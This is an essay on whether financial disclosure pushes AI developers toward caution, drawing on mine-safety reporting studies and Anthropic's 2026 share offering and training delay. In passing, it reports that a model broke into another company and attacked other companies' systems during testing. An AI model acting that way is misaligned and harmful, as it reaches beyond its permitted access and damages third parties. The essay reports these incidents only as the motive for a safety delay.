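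Annual reports suggest that the number of AI disclosures has grown faster than their specificity. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 listed companies. The share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4 percent in 2020 to 43 percent in 2024, but many of the statements were generic or didn't explain what the company was doing about the risk. Most of these companies use AI rather than build it, so the study is better evidence of how lawyers write disclosures than of what frontier developers disclose. Anthropic's account of its postponed training run was more specific than those generic statements, though it left out the cost.

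### What mine owners changed

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring mine owners registered with the SEC to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already on a government website, so the requirement only changed who was likely to see them.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, used this to measure the effect of publicity alone. With data from 2002 to 2013, they compared how 2,726 mines whose owners had to report and 23,533 whose owners didn't changed after the rule took effect. Safety citations per inspection hour fell by 11 percent more in the mines whose owners had to report, and injuries by 13 percent more. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9 percent.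 The published version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), reaches the same conclusions.

The two groups had followed similar trends before 2010 and had responded alike to a 2006 safety law that covered every mine. This suggests that the rule, and not just public outrage after the explosion, changed the listed companies. Inspectors also don't appear to have gone easier on companies that had to report serious citations. If they had, minor citations, which companies didn't have to report, should have increased, but they didn't. The fall in injuries also makes it more likely that the mines actually became safer.

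An effect of this size is useful but modest. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that accident rates fell by 18 to 80 percent in the second year after a disaster in the same state, while productivity fell by 11 percent. By the paper's estimate, the lost production was worth about two and a half times the safety gained. More caution is therefore not always worth the lost production, although the comparison is less informative for AI, where an accident could harm people far outside the company.

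The study is evidence that disclosure works under particular conditions. Government inspectors wrote the citations, every mine used the same categories, and the owners couldn't choose which serious citations to include. A risk factor drafted by a developer's own lawyers meets none of these conditions. The closest equivalent would be a rule requiring developers to list in each quarterly report the safety incidents they have already reported to California, or the failures an outside evaluator has recorded.

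The mining rule also had no materiality threshold. Berkshire Hathaway, a conglomerate, had to report on mines it owned through an energy company, however little they mattered to its results. A similar rule for AI developers would cover Alphabet and Microsoft, whose delays are too small to matter financially. The SEC's chairman, however, wants financial materiality to be the only standard.

### Readers with power, and readers without it

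Most people who read a developer's filings can't change its decisions. Founders control the votes at Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet, so other shareholders can't order a delay or dismiss whoever refused one. Microsoft is the only large listed developer whose founders don't control the votes.

Shareholders can put proposals on the ballot at annual meetings, asking for a report on AI risks, for example. These proposals are usually advisory, and the results need careful reading. Suppose 25 percent of all votes at Meta support one. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61 percent of the votes, so if he opposes it and everyone votes, the proposal has won

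25 ÷ (100 − 61) = 64 percent

of the votes he doesn't control. At Alphabet, where the founders hold just over half, the same result would mean about half of the other votes. At Microsoft it would simply mean that three-quarters of the votes went against the proposal. A board that wanted to know what outside shareholders thought would have to make this adjustment, and nothing obliges it to act on the answer.

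But the owners of mining shares couldn't close a mine either, and managers still changed their behaviour. Christensen and colleagues suggest several reasons. Managers may worry about the share price or feel ashamed of a bad record. Top executives also have to certify the financial reports, so every quarter they now see a safety record they could once ignore. Disclosure can therefore improve oversight by informing the people who sign the reports. At Anthropic, someone had to describe the break-ins and the postponed training run accurately enough for every director to sign the resulting document.

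Other readers of these disclosures have powers that shareholders lack. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can hold OpenAI to the terms of its restructuring, and a public report of an overridden safety objection would give them reason to ask questions. Staff can threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Amodei's proposed law would give regulators stronger powers. As Mathur describes it, they could block a commercial release, or even training and use inside the company, if they found the risk unacceptable. They would need the test results before launch, and no prospectus provides those.

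### Whether those readers want more caution

Investors in mining companies seem to have preferred safer mines. When a company filed notice that inspectors had issued an imminent-danger order, its shares fell by 0.41 percent on average, and mutual funds reduced their holdings. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, funds cut their ownership more than twice as much after these filings as they did when the same kind of order appeared only on the government website. Funds that advertise socially responsible investment reacted most.

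Those investors were reacting to news of danger. A safety delay shows caution, but its immediate financial effect is lost revenue, so an investor who would sell after reading that a model broke into another company might also sell after reading that the next model will be three months late. The mining study therefore supports disclosing incidents and overridden warnings much more strongly than disclosing delays.

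*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) gives some reason to expect pressure for speed. In its survey of 401 financial executives, about 80 percent said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay starting a new project even if the company lost some value as a result. The survey did not observe actual decisions, and founders with voting control have less to fear from a missed target than most executives do.

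The survey also suggests that the effect of earnings pressure depends on the form of restraint. Holding back a finished model lowers this quarter's revenue, so a finance chief with a target to meet would want it released. Postponing a training run can free chips for customers, which may make the quarter look better. A developer under pressure from investors might therefore be willing to announce delays to training runs but very reluctant to announce delays to releases.

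Research is divided on whether listed companies think less far ahead than private ones. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) found that listed companies invest less than comparable private ones and respond less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used American tax returns and found that listed companies invest more, particularly in research and development. Neither study is about safety, and an AI developer that invested more for the long term might spend the money on safeguards or on a larger model, so they can't settle whether Anthropic's listing will make it less careful.

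Directors may also come to view delays the way shareholders do. According to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026), Chris Liddell, one of the two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee, bought about $3.5 million of shares at the offering price. He now has a personal reason to care what a delay costs, though an accident would cost him money too.

### What Anthropic's share price can show

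In June, SAN suggested that a premium valuation for Anthropic would indicate that the market prefers safety to speed. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* said the company's status as a public benefit corporation could instead lead some investors to discount the shares.

Investors ordered almost seven times as many shares as were available, according to *Anthropic-Rally kühlt rasch ab* (2026), a German report of an analyst's comments. Anthropic had warned investors at length about the dangers of AI and disclosed a delay, but it still sold its shares at $83, above its planned range. The price then changed a lot in under two weeks.

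| Date in 2026 | Share price |
| --- | --- |
| 18 November, offering | $83.00 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 |
| About 24 November | About $78 |
| Last close before 30 November | $91.88 |
| 30 November, close, on the day of Amodei's essay | $106.45 |

The first-day figures come from The Paypers (2026), and the low of about $78 comes from finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Now Trading as ANT* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the shares rose by 15.9 percent on 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay to January. The rise may not mean that investors were rewarding restraint.

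News of the delay probably doesn't explain the rise in Anthropic's shares, which added about $260 billion to the company's value, counting shares promised but not yet issued. A six-week delay could hardly be worth that much to shareholders. MarketBeat classed the news of the delay as neutral and listed other reasons for the rise, including a rebound in AI stocks and the company's expected inclusion in a widely followed group of indexes, which would require some funds to buy the shares. About a third of the day's gain had come by the time the market opened. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so only part of the essay was news.

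The likely cost of a delay is also too small to see in a share price this unstable. The earlier estimate for holding back a finished model for three months was $3.75 billion in revenue. At the offering, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so the loss per share would be about

($3.75 billion ÷ $1,500 billion) × $83 = 21 cents.

Even the $33.75 billion loss from a gap that lasted a further year would come to less than $2 a share. Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 12 percent, or more than $11, on their second day. The mining researchers could detect an average fall of 0.41 percent because they had many filings to compare, whereas Anthropic has made only one such announcement since it listed.

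Even if the shares were steady, a high price wouldn't show that investors approve of restraint. Suppose an investor thinks Anthropic would be worth $1.7 trillion if it released everything as soon as possible, and expects its caution to reduce that by $100 billion. She dislikes the caution but still buys at $1.5 trillion, because she thinks the company is worth $1.6 trillion. Her purchase looks the same as that of someone who bought because of the caution. Axios expected most large institutions to spread their money across the big AI companies, and such buyers express no opinion about any one company's safety policy.

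The early buyers were also a small group who traded often. Only 7.4 percent of the company's shares were free to trade, which can exaggerate price movements. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that up to 20 percent of the offering was for individual investors. Individuals traded $700 million to $800 million of shares on the first day, but their purchases exceeded their sales by only about $60 million. Staff could sell a tenth of their shares that day, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

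Investors and analysts mostly gave financial reasons for their valuations. The Paypers reports that would-be buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, then at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November. Dan Ives, an analyst quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, called the final price a sign of "strong appetite" for a major AI listing. Analysts' targets for the share price ranged from $135 to $300, a gap much larger than any plausible estimate of what one delay costs.

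Anthropic was candid about danger and about one delay, and still raised a record sum in its offering. Another developer's finance chief can therefore no longer claim that investors will refuse to buy shares in a company that admits such things. But investors might react differently to a long delay at a company that was falling behind its competitors. Better evidence would be a record of what large shareholders ask for in meetings, or analysts' forecasts for the same company with and without a delay.

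### Disclosure before the decision

Most financial reports arrive too late to affect the decision they describe. Suppose a safety team objects to a model on 1 April, managers overrule the team and release the model on 15 April, and the company files its quarterly report on 10 May. Even if the report describes the objection in full, investors read about it 25 days after launch.

Mine owners must disclose the worst findings faster, telling investors within four business days when an inspector orders them to deal with an imminent danger. In the example, the same deadline would make the objection public by about 7 April, a week before launch. But an inspector's order is a clear event that the mine owner doesn't control. At an AI developer, managers would decide whether an objection was serious enough to disclose, and they would often be the people who wanted to overrule it. The rule would work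 much better if an embedded evaluator or the company's safety officer could trigger the deadline.

A late report can still influence later decisions. Safety citations appear in a mine owner's annual report months after the events, but injuries still fell, presumably because managers wanted the next report to look better. AI developers release models several times a year, so the same deterrent could work on them. It would do little to prevent a single catastrophic failure, because the company might never publish another report.

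Anthropic disclosed its postponed training run before the run was due to start, which gave readers an unusual chance to respond. They could decline to buy the shares if they thought the delay was too long, or write to the trust or a regulator if they thought it was too short. However, they did not know the exact dates, so they had little basis for arguing either position.

### How disclosure could backfire

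Investors who learn what a delay costs may ask for fewer delays. SAN imagined earnings calls at which shareholders complain that a rival released a better model while Anthropic was being careful. This is plausible given the executives' answers about earnings targets and how quickly investors cut their valuations after Anthropic's October briefing. There is no public example yet of investors making a developer shorten a safety delay, but Anthropic has been listed for only a few weeks and the older companies rarely report such delays.

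Companies can partly limit the investor pressure that comes from disclosing the cost of a safety delay. Anthropic's founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can ignore complaints from other shareholders, at least while they agree with each other. A company can also publish the reason for the delay alongside its cost. Investors who read that a delay cost $2 billion are less likely to object if they also read that the model attacked other companies' systems in tests, because an early release could have cost them more. This won't persuade an investor who plans to sell within a month, or one who expects strangers to bear the harm.

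The second danger is that managers will avoid finding things they would have to report. Suppose a test costs almost nothing and has a 10 percent chance of revealing a fault. Left alone, the fault would cost the company $300 million in accidents, and fixing it costs $100 million. The test is then worth

0.10 × ($300 million − $100 million) = $20 million.

If the company must also announce the fault, and the announcement costs it $250 million in lost sales, the value of the test becomes

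0.10 × ($300 million − $100 million − $250 million) = −$5 million.

A manager who thought only about money would skip the test, and the disclosure rule would have made the model more dangerous. Managers could also run the test and describe the result as just below the threshold for reporting. Christensen and colleagues cite earlier research which found that restaurant hygiene inspectors became more likely to award scores just above the cutoff for a better grade once they knew customers would see the grades. The inspectors did this even though they didn't work for the restaurants, whereas an AI developer's testers work for the company whose results they grade.

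The mining study found no sign of such downgrading, but government inspectors visit underground mines at least four times a year whether or not the owner wants them. AI developers can partly copy that protection by agreeing on a list of standard tests and publishing which ones they ran and which they skipped. A skipped test would then attract attention, so the manager in the example would gain nothing by not looking. This helps with known dangers, but it can't make anyone look for dangers that aren't on the list. Searching for those depends on staff who are curious and aren't afraid of what happens to them if they find something.

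Developers could also report sensitive findings confidentially to a regulator, as California law already requires for some incidents. This would reduce both investor pressure and the incentive to hide results. But mine safety records were public for a decade before they appeared in financial reports, and safety improved only once more people were likely to see them. Confidential reports would not attract that attention, so the regulator receiving them would need the power to order the developer to wait.
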